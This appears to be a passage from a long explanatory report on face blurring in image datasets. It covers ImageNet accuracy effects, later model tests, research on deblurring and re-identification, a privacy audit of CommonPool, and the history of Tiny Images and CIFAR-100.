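An average over 1,000 categories can hide large losses in a few. The team expected accuracy to fall most in categories where the blur covered the largest share of the picture, and this was broadly right. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.30 points in categories where blurring covered less than 1 per cent of the image area, and by 4.04 points where it covered 8 per cent or more. The correlation between blurred area and loss was only 0.44, since a large blurred face need not hide the object being classified, such as a bus.

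Whether the face overlaps the object matters more directly. Many ImageNet images already had boxes around their objects, so the team could calculate how much of each object a face box covered.

| Category | Share of the object covered by faces | Loss in top-5 accuracy from blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.09% | 8.93 points |
| Mask | 24.84% | 8.71 points |
| Snorkel | 30.51% | 6.00 points |

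Harmonicas, masks and snorkels are held or worn against the face, so a box that covers the mouth also covers much of the object, and blurring it removes detail the network needs to identify the object. The team checked this with Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image contributed most to a network's answer. In the original examples, the network relied on the harmonica or the mask, but in the blurred versions it relied on other parts of the picture and gave the wrong answer.

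Each category has 50 validation images, so a loss of nearly nine points in one category means four or five more mistakes. That hardly changes the overall score, but it would matter to someone building a system to check whether hospital staff are wearing masks, who would need different training pictures.

### Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies

The largest changes in top-1 accuracy were in categories where faces could not explain them. After blurring, the networks recognised Eskimo dogs much less often and Siberian huskies much more often, though most pictures of either dog contain no human face. The same thing happened with several other pairs of similar categories.

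| Category that lost accuracy | Change in top-1 accuracy | Category that gained accuracy | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | −12.8 | Siberian husky | +16.9 |
| Projectile | −13.9 | Missile | +14.2 |
| Tub | −7.6 | Bathtub | +7.1 |
| American chameleon | −8.3 | Green lizard | +3.6 |

Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies look so alike that a network's choice between them is close to arbitrary. Networks trained on the original pictures tended to choose "Eskimo dog", while those trained on blurred pictures tended to choose "Siberian husky", so accuracy rose for huskies by roughly as much as it fell for Eskimo dogs. Average accuracy across the two categories rose slightly with blurring, from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, changed by less than half a percentage point for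 either dog.

These changes show that a category's top-1 score can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the quality of its pictures. They do not mean that blurring made networks worse at recognising Eskimo dogs. The shifts for the dogs are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, so something about the blurred data consistently affects the scores, but Yang and colleagues do not identify what it is.

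### Training on blurred pictures and using ordinary ones

In most uses, a model trained on blurred images will be given images of people whose faces are not blurred. When the team trained the 15 networks on blurred images and tested them on the originals, they lost 0.9 points of top-1 accuracy on average, compared with 0.7 when the test images were also blurred. MobileNet lost the most, 1.4 points. The loss was also small in the reverse test, where 24 networks that others had trained on the original images lost an average of 0.7 points of top-5 accuracy on blurred ones.

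Researchers also use ImageNet for pretraining. They train a network on its roughly 1.28 million training images, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection for the task they care about. Many more people use networks pretrained on ImageNet than compete on its test, so the team also tried fine-tuning on four tasks, starting from networks pretrained on original, blurred or overlaid images.

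| Task | Network | Original | Blurred | Overlaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10), top-1 accuracy | ResNet34 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Recognising scenes (SUN), top-1 accuracy | ResNet34 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| Finding objects in a picture (PASCAL VOC), mean average precision | ResNet50 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| Describing faces (CelebA), mean average precision | ResNet34 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 56.4 |

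Mean average precision measures how well a network finds the right things while avoiding false alarms. For the first three tasks, hiding the faces made almost no difference. PASCAL VOC has a category for people, and networks pretrained on blurred images found people as well as those pretrained on unblurred images (84.8 against 84.4). ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, was a partial exception, losing 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on SUN after blurred pretraining.

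The fourth task is the hardest test because the network has to decide from a portrait whether someone is smiling, wears glasses and so on. The team fine-tuned eight networks on 5,000 portraits. Six did at least as well after pretraining on blurred images as after pretraining on the originals, while AlexNet lost 4.8 points and ShuffleNet lost 3.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that blurring does not harm pretraining even for a task about faces, and suggest that the networks learn only general visual features from ImageNet and learn about faces during fine-tuning.

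That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other tasks. Most of the gains are within the variation between runs. The largest is 8.1 points for ResNet50, but something probably went wrong in its runs with the original images, because it scored 42.8 after pretraining on them and 48.7 with no pretraining. The eight networks average 53.1 after pretraining on the original images and 53.6 after pretraining on blurred ones. Without ResNet50, the averages are 54.6 and 54.0, so the original images come out ahead. The results rule out a large loss of accuracy from blurring, but they are too noisy to show that the two kinds of pretraining are equally good for faces.

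### Later tests on newer models

The paper's 15 networks, designed between 2012 and 2018, are all convolutional, meaning they examine an image through small sliding filters. Many later vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Yang and colleagues' poster for the 2022 conference adds one transformer, Swin-B. Its top-1 accuracy was 83.5 per cent on original images, 83.0 on blurred images and 82.6 on overlaid images, so it lost about as much as the older networks.

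Training data has also changed. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned web images rather than from a fixed list of labels. Researchers test them "zero-shot", meaning the model must choose the category name that best fits a picture without any training on that test. Two groups have trained models of this kind on images with faces blurred by the method above. The organisers of the *DataComp* competition did so when they decided to blur faces by default for everyone who downloaded their web images. At Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) trained MetaCLIP from scratch on 2.1 billion image-caption pairs for *Privacy Blur*, and also repeated the original experiment with ResNet-50.

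| Source | Model | Test | Original | Blurred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataComp* | CLIP, first selection of training images | ImageNet, zero-shot | 20.9 | 19.6 | 1.3 |
| *DataComp* | CLIP, second selection of training images | ImageNet, zero-shot | 28.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.85 | 74.98 | 0.87 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | MetaCLIP | ImageNet, zero-shot | 64.83 | 64.35 | 0.48 |
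| Mahloujifar and colleagues | MetaCLIP | CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 72.75 | 70.64 | 2.11 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | MetaCLIP | Traffic signs, zero-shot | 35.52 | 38.98 | −3.46 |

On ImageNet itself, the accuracy losses are close to those found in 2022. The DataComp organisers call their loss of 1.3 points negligible, though it is about 6 per cent of the model's original accuracy of 20.9 per cent. The Meta team's loss for ResNet-50 is about twice what Yang and colleagues found for the same network. Unlike Yang and colleagues, the Meta team used only software to find the faces.

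MetaCLIP's accuracy on traffic signs rose by 3.46 points when faces were blurred. There is no obvious reason why hiding faces should help a model recognise traffic signs, so the gain suggests that results on these smaller tests can move by a few points through chance alone. The loss on CIFAR-100 may be partly chance too. The test's five categories of people don't seem to explain it, because the loss was only 0.80 points when the Meta team covered the faces with black boxes, which hide more. Blurring also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than black boxes did (0.87 points against 0.76), although the team's own summary describes blurring as the most accurate of the methods it tried. The differences between the methods are probably too small to rank them. The Meta team's main concern was whether someone could undo the blur, rather than accuracy.

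These tests support the original finding for classification, including for a transformer trained on billions of images. However, the MetaCLIP model tested uses one of the smaller standard transformers, and none of the experiments involved training a large chatbot that can discuss pictures.

### Tasks where blurring costs more

The losses are larger when the model has to locate people and their body parts. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) reports tests on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people are often close to the camera. Blurring the faces in the training images reduced a model's score for locating points on the body by more than 10 per cent. Those points include the eyes, ears and nose, which the blur hid. On two collections of street scenes for self-driving cars, blurring made little difference, because most faces covered less than 1 per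 cent of the image.

The Meta team also used COCO and found smaller losses. After blurring, the score of its model for matching pixels to places on the body fell from 63.5 to 61.7, and that of its model for outlining objects fell from 38.6 to 37.7. Covering faces completely lowered the outlining model's score for drawing boxes around objects by about 2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for a similar model in the 2023 study. The two groups used different software and settings, and neither result explains the other. Both groups found a larger proportional loss for models that work on the human body than for object outlining.

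Transformers may also be more sensitive in such tasks. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) reports that, in Lee and colleagues' 2024 tests on COCO, hiding people and vehicles affected convolutional networks less than transformers of similar size. Lee and colleagues also found that objects which often appear with people became harder to recognise when the people were hidden, as with harmonicas in ImageNet.

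Chen and colleagues studied searching a collection for similar pictures. They trained DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels, on portraits and documents with the sensitive parts blurred, pixelated or masked, and compared its search results with those of a model trained on the original images. A model trained on originals and then applied to altered images came closer to the original results than any model trained on altered images. This finding is useful to an organisation that wants its search tool to behave as before. As a measure of quality, the comparison favours the model trained on originals, because that model's results were treated as correct. Training on originals also does not help the makers of a public dataset, who would have to keep using the unblurred pictures.

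Blurring faces poses the most obvious risk to models that generate images, since a model trained only on blurred faces has no clear ones to learn from. The DataComp organisers warned of this when they made blurring their default. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports the effect on a model that generates a scene from a map of what should go where. On COCO, training on blurred faces worsened the model's FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, by 1.8 points, and its score for following the map by 5.0 points. On street scenes the losses were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The researchers compared their own run on blurred images with results that the model's makers had published for the originals, so part of the difference may come from how the two groups ran the model.

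Some researchers use the blurred images despite the loss of accuracy. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the face-blurred ImageNet for all its experiments "to avoid privacy leakage". It has no models trained on the original version for comparison, so its results cannot show how much the blurring reduced quality.

*Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) used an image generator to redraw the sensitive parts of photographs, replacing real people with invented ones. Classifiers trained on the redrawn pictures were about as accurate as those trained on the originals. The face-hiding methods in the comparison also replace faces, so the study does not show whether redrawing is better than blurring. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested already-trained models that answer questions about pictures.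 When the pictures were blurred, the answers were on average 75 per cent similar to those for the originals, by a measure that compares meaning. A different answer is not necessarily worse, and the figure does not show how a model trained on blurred faces from the start would perform.

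## What face blurring does not protect

Yang and colleagues recommended face blurring but warned that it "does not provide any formal guarantee of privacy", because people and programs may still recognise someone from cues such as height and clothing. Their main worry about their own work was that others would mistake blurring for such a guarantee. They measured how blurring affects accuracy but left its effect on privacy to other researchers.

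Formal guarantees are hard to get for photographs. Differential privacy, which Prabhu and Birhane recommended, would require that nobody could reliably tell one person's hidden face from anyone else's. Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta suggest a looser standard, under which each hidden face need only be hard to tell from those of a certain number of other people.

Gaussian blurring protects faces poorly because it spreads information out without destroying much of it. Suppose a simple blur mixes two neighbouring pixels, a and b, and the published values are 0.75a + 0.25b = 150 and 0.25a + 0.75b = 110. Anyone who knows the weights can solve the two equations and find that a was 170 and b was 90. Pixelation, which replaces a block of pixels with their average, would turn both into 130. Many other pairs of pixels have the same average, so nobody could work out the originals from the average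 alone. A solid patch replaces the pixels with a fixed colour that doesn't depend on their original values.

### Undoing the blur

Blurring software rounds its results, so in practice an attacker cannot simply solve the equations. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for an approximate answer instead:

x* = argmin_x ‖y − G(x, p)‖

In this formula, y is the published picture, G is the blurring software, p is its settings, and x* is the picture whose blurred version is closest to y. The search starts from random noise. A program blurs the image, compares the result with the published picture, adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times. The team had to reproduce every rounding step in two common software libraries, as well as the way the ImageNet method fades the blur out around a face.

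The attacker must know the software, its settings and the blurred area. That is a lot to assume in general, but realistic for ImageNet, because Yang and colleagues published their code and face boxes.

Measuring the attack's success on faces would have meant identifying real people, so the Meta team used handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates. The team blurred each picture, ran the attack, and checked whether a program trained on clear pictures could read the result. The table gives the share of digits or characters that the program read correctly.

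| Pictures | Blur radius, as a share of the picture's diagonal | Blurred | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1/10 (ImageNet's setting) | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 1/7 | 12.9% | 58.8% |
| House numbers | 1/10 (ImageNet's setting) | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| House numbers | 1/7 | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| Licence plates | 1/50 | 35% | 88% |
| Licence plates | 1/40 | 26% | 60% |

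The same programs read 98.8 per cent of clear handwritten digits and 94.5 per cent of clear house numbers, so at ImageNet's setting the attack recovered most of what the blur had hidden. A wider blur gave better protection, but still not good protection. Pixelating plates into a grid of four by four blocks defeated the attack. The program read 24.6 per cent of the characters on pixelated plates both before and after the attack, close to the 22 per cent it scored when each plate was a single flat colour.

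These figures do not measure how many ImageNet faces someone could recover. A digit has only ten possible values and a simple shape, while telling similar people apart takes finer detail. The team restored some blurred faces as an illustration but did not measure whether anyone could recognise them. The experiment does show that a picture blurred at ImageNet's setting holds much more information than a viewer can see.

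The ImageNet team could have avoided this weakness by covering faces with grey patches, which reduced accuracy only slightly more than blurring did. When the Meta team replaced each face with its average colour, ResNet-50 lost 0.49 points of top-1 accuracy, a little over half of what it lost from blurring.

### Training a network to recognise blurred faces

An attacker may be able to identify someone in a blurred photograph without restoring the face. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, ran photographs of known people through YouTube's face-blurring tool and trained a neural network to name the person in each blurred picture. In one test, which used eight training photographs and two test photographs of each of 40 people, the network named 57 per cent of the blurred faces correctly, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

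Pixelation did even worse in that test, where the network identified more than 95 per cent of faces correctly. In a larger set of 530 celebrities, the network identified 57 per cent of pixelated faces, compared with 0.19 per cent for guessing. The Meta team found that pixelation resists attack, but it used coarser grids, with at most 16 blocks on each photograph. The coarsest grid in the 40-person test still left about 40. Pixelation protects people only when the blocks are very large.

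A network of this kind can only identify people whose pictures were in its training data. The operator of a social network could use it to find out which of several hundred users appears in a picture, but it would be of little use to a typical ImageNet user, who has a blurred picture of a stranger and no list of candidates.

Later papers also report that people can be identified from blurred faces. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that matched blurred celebrity portraits to the right identity with 95.9 per cent accuracy. *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports tests of several ways of hiding faces in a system that answers questions about pictures. More than 29 per cent of people remained identifiable after Gaussian blurring,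 and also after DP-Pix, which pixelates a face and adds random noise. DP-Pix had done well in the Meta team's tests, so its protection probably depends on the settings too. Both papers propose a rival method, which gives their researchers a reason to stress the failures of blurring.

*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), however, argued that a strong Gaussian blur effectively removes the detail of a face, and that the deblurring tools of the time worked only on slight or motion blur. It also noted that Google had blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major incident of deblurring. The strength of the blur does matter, since the Meta team's attack did worse against a wider blur, but ImageNet's blur is too weak for that argument to apply. Street View's record suggests that few people have tried to deblur the faces, or that those who succeeded did not disclose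 it.

### Recognising people without their faces

Even when nobody can restore a blurred face, the rest of the person remains in the picture. *Faceless Person Recognition: Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) describes an early experiment on how much the rest reveals about who the person is. The experiment used about 40,000 photographs of roughly 2,000 people from Flickr albums. The system received an average of ten labelled pictures of each person, then had to recognise the same people in other pictures by combining features of the head, the body and the whole scene.

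The researchers hid heads with a blur like YouTube's or with a black patch. They separated cases where the labelled and unlabelled pictures came from the same event, so people usually wore the same clothes, from cases where the pictures came from different days.

| Heads in the pictures | Correct, same event | Correct, different days |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
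| Blacked out | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.0% | 4.7% |

When photos came from a single event, hiding people's heads did little to protect them, because their clothes and the setting were enough to identify them. It helped much more when the photos came from different days. In both situations, blurring protected people less than blacking out, which fits the evidence that a blurred face still holds information.

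A second version of the system compared all the people in an album with one another, so that an easy picture of someone could help it recognise them in a harder one. In the final test, with every head blacked out, this version recognised 71.3 per cent of people at the same event and 23.9 per cent on different days, which is 12 times better than chance. The system did not use dates, locations or comments, which a real attacker often has. Its networks date from 2012, and newer ones would probably do better.

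The experiment gave the system labelled photographs of everyone it had to recognise, but ImageNet has no such labels. The danger for people in ImageNet comes from someone who can also see other pictures of them. For example, the bridegroom whose photograph went from a studio's Flickr page into the dataset may be easy to identify if the studio's album is still online, because he appears there in the same suit, in front of the same church, with his face visible. An attacker might not need to recognise him, because the blurred version keeps the whole background and a search for similar pictures could find the original.

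More recent work confirms that bodies identify people well. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compared a face-recognition model with a whole-body model on pictures of people whose clothing often covered part of the face. The whole-body model was better at matching pictures of the same person, and adding the face model's results made it slightly worse. The survey *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022) lists cues that remain when a face is hidden, including body shape, tattoos, birthmarks and, in video, the way a person walks. Someone can also use clothing to tell that two hidden faces belong to the same person, without knowing who that person is.

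Hiding the whole body gives more protection. Aufschläger and colleagues built a system that finds each person in a picture and uses an image generator to replace them with a different person in the same pose, with clothes in randomly chosen colours. They tested it on a standard dataset for matching people across cameras, with 1,400 search pictures of 700 people. A matching program's top result was the right person for 62.4 per cent of searches at baseline and 16.9 per cent after the redrawing, which is still far better than chance among 700 people.

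Blurring a face leaves the setting visible, and the setting can also reveal things about people. Aufschläger and colleagues cite tests in which AI models that read both pictures and text inferred private details with up to 76.4 per cent accuracy from pictures that showed nobody. In another test they cite, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, placed 99 per cent of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area using street layouts and building styles. On photographs of people at private homes, its median error fell to 1.09 kilometres when it could search the web and zoom in. Newer models are probably more accurate.

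### What else a photograph can show

Yang and colleagues warned that hiding faces is not enough, and cited a list of 42 kinds of private information that can appear in a picture. The list comes from *Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility* (2018), by Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele, who wanted software to find and black out such information before people share their photographs. They started with 67 privacy attributes from American and European privacy law and the rules of social networks. They kept the 42 that someone could outline in a picture, and merged overlapping ones, such as partial and complete faces, into 24 classes.

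| Type | Classes |
|---|---|
| Words | Name, home address, phone number, email address, birth date, date or time, location, landmark |
| People | Face, whole person, nudity, physical disability, medical history, fingerprint |
| Marks and objects | Licence plate, handwriting, signature |
| Documents | Passport, driving licence, credit card, student card, mail, receipt, ticket |

The whole-person class represents several of the original attributes, including gender, race, skin colour and relationships. The ImageNet team set out to hide only the face, one of the 24 classes, though its workers also marked some nudity. Pictures of parcels with readable addresses or cars with readable licence plates went into the blurred version unchanged.

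Eleven of the 25 attributes that Orekondy and colleagues left out, including religion and occupation, are harder to hide than those they kept because the whole scene usually reveals them, as when someone stands in a church. No patch would hide this information and leave a useful picture, so the only remedy is not to share the picture.

Orekondy and colleagues also studied how much of a picture people must hide. They blacked out different amounts of each attribute and asked online workers whether it was still visible. When the patch covered the attribute exactly, the workers judged 94 per cent of the pictures private. Smaller patches usually failed, and larger ones added little. Words took up less than 1 per cent of a picture on average, so hiding them removes almost none of it. Documents filled about 45 per cent, so blacking out a passport may leave little worth keeping.

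Five people spent about 800 hours outlining private information by hand in 8,473 pictures, or nearly six minutes a picture. At that rate, ImageNet-1K would take about 135,000 hours. The true figure would be lower, because these pictures were chosen for their private content and many of ImageNet's have none. Software could do some of the work, since the researchers' automatic method did 83 per cent as well as redaction by hand. Yang and colleagues agreed that hiding all 42 attributes would be ideal but thought it "may not be immediately feasible".

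### How many faces automatic blurring missed in CommonPool

ImageNet's makers had people check every face box, which is not possible for much larger datasets. CommonPool, which the organisers of the DataComp competition released in 2023, has 12.8 billion images with captions, gathered from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Users download a table of web addresses and a script that fetches the images. By default, the script uses ImageNet's method to blur every face that a detection program called SCRFD has marked. Hong and colleagues tested how well the blurring works and looked for other personal information in the collection.

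In April 2025 the researchers downloaded the smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 per cent of the whole. They then ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random entries. Rekognition found at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found that 234 had no face and 357 showed drawings or cartoons. The other 854 showed real people whose faces the default blurring would have left clear.

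The estimate for the whole collection follows from that count:

854 ÷ 100,000 = 0.854 per cent

0.854 per cent × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Because they used a random sample, Hong and colleagues give a range of 100 to 119 million images, with 95 per cent confidence. The true number is probably higher, because they did not count faces that both detectors missed, or images where SCRFD found one face and missed another. But about a fifth of the links in the smallest version no longer worked by April 2025, so a new user might receive fewer of these images than estimated.

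SCRFD's error rate was not unusually high. It found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, though some of these were false alarms, so the 854 are roughly 3 or 4 per cent of the images with faces. The total is so large because the collection is so large. The DataComp organisers had also tested Rekognition, which found more of the faces and made fewer false detections. Hong and colleagues suggest that the organisers chose SCRFD because it is fast and free.

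Most of the missed faces were small, under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. Many would be hard to recognise even without a blur, but the researchers also found many clear, high-quality faces. Of the 854 images, 155 also included a location, 52 included a name and 48 showed a child under 13. Scaling up as before gives about 7 million images with names in the whole collection, give or take 2 million. The missed faces were also darker on average than those SCRFD had found. Hong and colleagues note that this may be because face detectors are known to do worse on darker skin, but brightness in a photograph is only a rough guide to skin colour.

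Users can also switch off the blurring with a setting in the download script. The script blurs images only as each user downloads them, so the originals remain on the web. The table lists the position of every detected face so the script can blur it, but anyone can use those positions to extract the faces instead. The ImageNet team published its face boxes too, to help privacy research, and anyone who has the original images can use the boxes the same way.

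### Documents, children and location data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues searched the rest of the sample with automatic tools, including a program that reads text inside images and a Microsoft tool called Presidio, which detects names, card numbers and similar information. Presidio made many errors, often mistaking random strings of digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked its results by eye and counted only what they could confirm.

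| What they looked for | How they checked it | What they found in the 0.1 per cent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Keywords and Presidio, then by eye | Examples of credit cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, with no total |
| Résumés and cover letters | Keywords, then by eye, then a match with an online profile | 168 belonging to people they could trace |
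| Full names with religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation | Presidio and keywords, then by eye | 142 entries |
| Children's details on websites certified under American child-privacy rules | Every image from 52 such sites, by eye | 315 images, of which 14 showed a child's face and 14 gave a name |
| Precise locations in image files | Location data extracted again from 5,000 images | Exact coordinates in 28.6 per cent |

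The résumé count came from strict checks. A keyword search produced 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still downloaded. The researchers removed anything illegible or obviously invented, which left 805. They then searched the web for each person and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page matched the name and at least three other details, such as job title, city and graduation year. That left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole collection. The published range is 136,000 to 200,000, and the "at least 136,000" figure is its lower end.

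Even the top of the range is likely too low, because the search used only English keywords and many real people have no public profile. Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address. Others listed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the writer's children, and some gave contact details for referees, who may not have known that the document was online. Blurring the portrait on a résumé would leave all of these details readable.

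Unlike the aunt in the wedding photograph, many people had published their résumés themselves, but they did so to reach employers, and most of the documents whose age the researchers could trace were online before 2022. Many of the 142 entries that linked a name to a sensitive detail also contained information that people had chosen to make public for another purpose. One showed a high-school student at a queer event and came from a news article for which the student had given an interview. Of those 142 images, 139 showed faces, and SCRFD had marked faces in only 119. The caption still gave the name even where the blur worked.

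The researchers found more serious personal details about children through keyword searches than on the certified sites. These included a passport, birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. Most came from news articles and blogs, where parents may have agreed to publication. A wider search of sites classed as safe for children found mostly toys and cartoons, so the audit does not suggest that such sites are a major source of personal information.

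Cameras and phones write information into image files that does not appear in the picture. These Exif tags can include the coordinates where the photo was taken and the name of the camera's owner. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. If 28.6 per cent of these hold exact coordinates, that is about 29,000 images, or some 29 million in the whole collection. About 6 per cent of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in the tags. The download script extracts these tags and stores them with each image, so a user who leaves face blurring on still receives them.

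People have little control over such material. In one case, the researchers found a military document with a Social Security number and traced it to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

The audit covers a single download of 0.1% of the collection, and the researchers present their figures as minimums. CommonPool is also a harder case than ImageNet, because ImageNet's labels are for objects and people have checked its face boxes. CommonPool's makers warn users in its accompanying document that it probably contains sensitive data.

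### Blurring without permission

Even if blurring covered every face and made everyone unrecognisable, researchers would still be using people's pictures to train software without having asked them. People who object to that use, rather than to the risk of recognition, would have the same objection to the blurred dataset as to the original.

Yang and colleagues call hiding faces an "important first step". The argument for it is that partial protection is better than none, and the evidence supports this. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, blurring heads cut recognition across different days from 47.4 to 28.8 per cent. In CommonPool, the automatic blur covers at least one face in the great majority of images that contain faces. Most people who browse a dataset have neither the skill nor the motive to reverse a blur, so a bystander is better off with a blurred face than a clear one.

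Face blurring can do harm if people treat it as complete protection. Hong and colleagues argue that flawed blurring gives dataset makers a false sense that they have met their obligations, which is close to what Yang and colleagues feared. A curator might include a collection of family photographs they would otherwise have left out because the faces are blurred, which would leave the people in it worse off than if blurring were not an option. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

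Blurring also makes it harder for people to object. Someone who wants a picture removed must first find it, and searching a dataset for their own face will not turn up the pictures in which it is blurred.

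## CIFAR-100, its withdrawn source, and old copies that stay in use

A dataset's makers can also withdraw pictures instead of blurring them, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did in 2020 with 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton had used that collection to make CIFAR-100, which stayed online.

### How MIT gathered 80 million small pictures

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a very simple recognition program would need. Such a program compares a new picture with every picture in its collection and labels it according to the closest matches. This works only if the collection already holds something similar to almost anything a user might show it, so the researchers set out to collect pictures of everything with a name.

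They took every non-abstract noun in WordNet, the database that also gave ImageNet its categories, and searched for each one on seven search engines, including Google, Flickr and AltaVista. Their program ran for eight months, kept at most 3,000 pictures per word and downloaded about 97 million. After they removed single-colour pictures and repeats under the same word, 79,302,017 were left, covering 75,062 nouns. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived because they had no room to store the originals. The collection took up 760 gigabytes and fitted on one hard disk.

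Torralba and colleagues relied on the size of their dataset to make up for wrong labels, whereas ImageNet's makers paid people to check the search results. Torralba and colleagues checked a sample of 3,526 pictures by hand and found that, beyond the first hundred or so results for a word, only about 44 per cent showed what the word named. Almost all the other pictures went in unchecked. They also left the list of nouns unedited, and it included slurs and the names of individuals, such as American presidents.

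About 23 per cent of the pictures, some 18 million, had people in them. Torralba and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because with so many examples to compare, their simple program could recognise people about as well as software designed only for that task.

### The slurs in Tiny Images and MIT's reasons for withdrawing it

When Prabhu and Birhane audited ImageNet in 2020, they also looked at Tiny Images, which they said nobody had audited before. They found racist and misogynistic slurs among its category names. They charted the number of pictures in some of these categories and showed examples from one named after a slur for Black people. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, said thousands of pictures had such labels. The audit's analysis of sexual content covered only ImageNet, although VentureBeat described it as covering Tiny Images.

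The Register, a technology news site, looked at the pictures labelled with one insult for women. They included pornographic actresses, but also a portrait of a woman and a mother holding her baby beside Santa Claus. A search engine had wrongly returned the mother's picture for that word, and the picture kept the label because nobody checked the results.

The Register put the findings to MIT, which had taken the collection offline by the time The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) appeared on 1 July. Torralba apologised and told The Register that the laboratory had not known about the offensive labels and had taken the data offline to remove them. In its own statement, however, the laboratory made the withdrawal permanent because the pictures were too small to inspect by hand. The team also wrote that offensive pictures and terms alienate people, and asked researchers "to refrain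 from using" the collection, according to Information Age's *MIT pulls derogatory AI training database*.

Inspecting the collection by hand was indeed impractical. At one second per picture, a person would need about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work, and would still misread some of the pictures. MIT could have deleted the categories with offensive names without looking at any pictures, much as the ImageNet team had done with its categories for people, but this would have left any offensive pictures that the search engines had returned for harmless words.

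None of these reasons concerns consent. By MIT's reasoning, a collection of the same size with clean labels and no offensive pictures could have stayed online, even if nobody had asked the people in it for consent either.

The audit's influence is much clearer here than in the blurring of faces in ImageNet. Lero calls the withdrawal a direct result of the audit, while Prabhu and Birhane describe it as a response to press coverage of their audit, so the two accounts are compatible.

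### How Krizhevsky's team made CIFAR-100

Eleven years earlier, the unreliable labels had made the collection hard for researchers in Toronto to use in object recognition experiments, as Krizhevsky (2009) explains in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. His team paid people to sort the pictures for a small number of classes. The labellers were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the team then checked every label. It also compared the pictures with one another to remove duplicates.

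The team first made CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and then CIFAR-100. Both are named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which paid for the work. The team arranged CIFAR-100's classes in 20 groups of five so that researchers could see whether a program confuses similar things more often than dissimilar ones.

One of these groups, "people", holds the dataset's 3,000 pictures of people, 2,500 for training and 500 for testing. Three of its five classes (baby, boy and girl) show children, for a total of 1,800 pictures.

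The number of real people in the group may be a little lower. Barz and Denzler noticed in *Do we train on test data?* that CIFAR-100 contains some line drawings and cartoons, which the rules for CIFAR-10 had excluded. Krizhevsky describes the method for the two datasets as identical, but the CIFAR-100 labelling instructions were never published, so outsiders can't tell what the labellers accepted as a "boy". People probably also appear by chance in other classes, such as bicycle and couch, and no published count includes them.

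The Toronto team removed most of what MIT later objected to by using ordinary words as class names and having someone look at every picture. On consent, though, CIFAR-100 is harder to defend than ImageNet-1K, where most people are in the picture by accident. For CIFAR-100's "girl" class, a paid worker marked each photograph as a good example of a girl, and a researcher confirmed the label.

### What a viewer can recognise at 32 by 32 pixels

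Torralba and colleagues tested how small a picture can get before people stop understanding it. They asked six people to sort 585 colour photographs, shown at five sizes, into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, street and coast. At 32 by 32 pixels the participants were right more than 80 per cent of the time, about 7 per cent worse than at 256 by 256. They did much worse at sizes below 32 by 32.

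In a second test, four people looked for cars in pictures shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side. They missed about one car in ten but still did better than the best programs of the time, which used the full-size pictures. Viewers relied heavily on context. When the researchers cut out the smallest objects and showed them alone, nobody could identify them.

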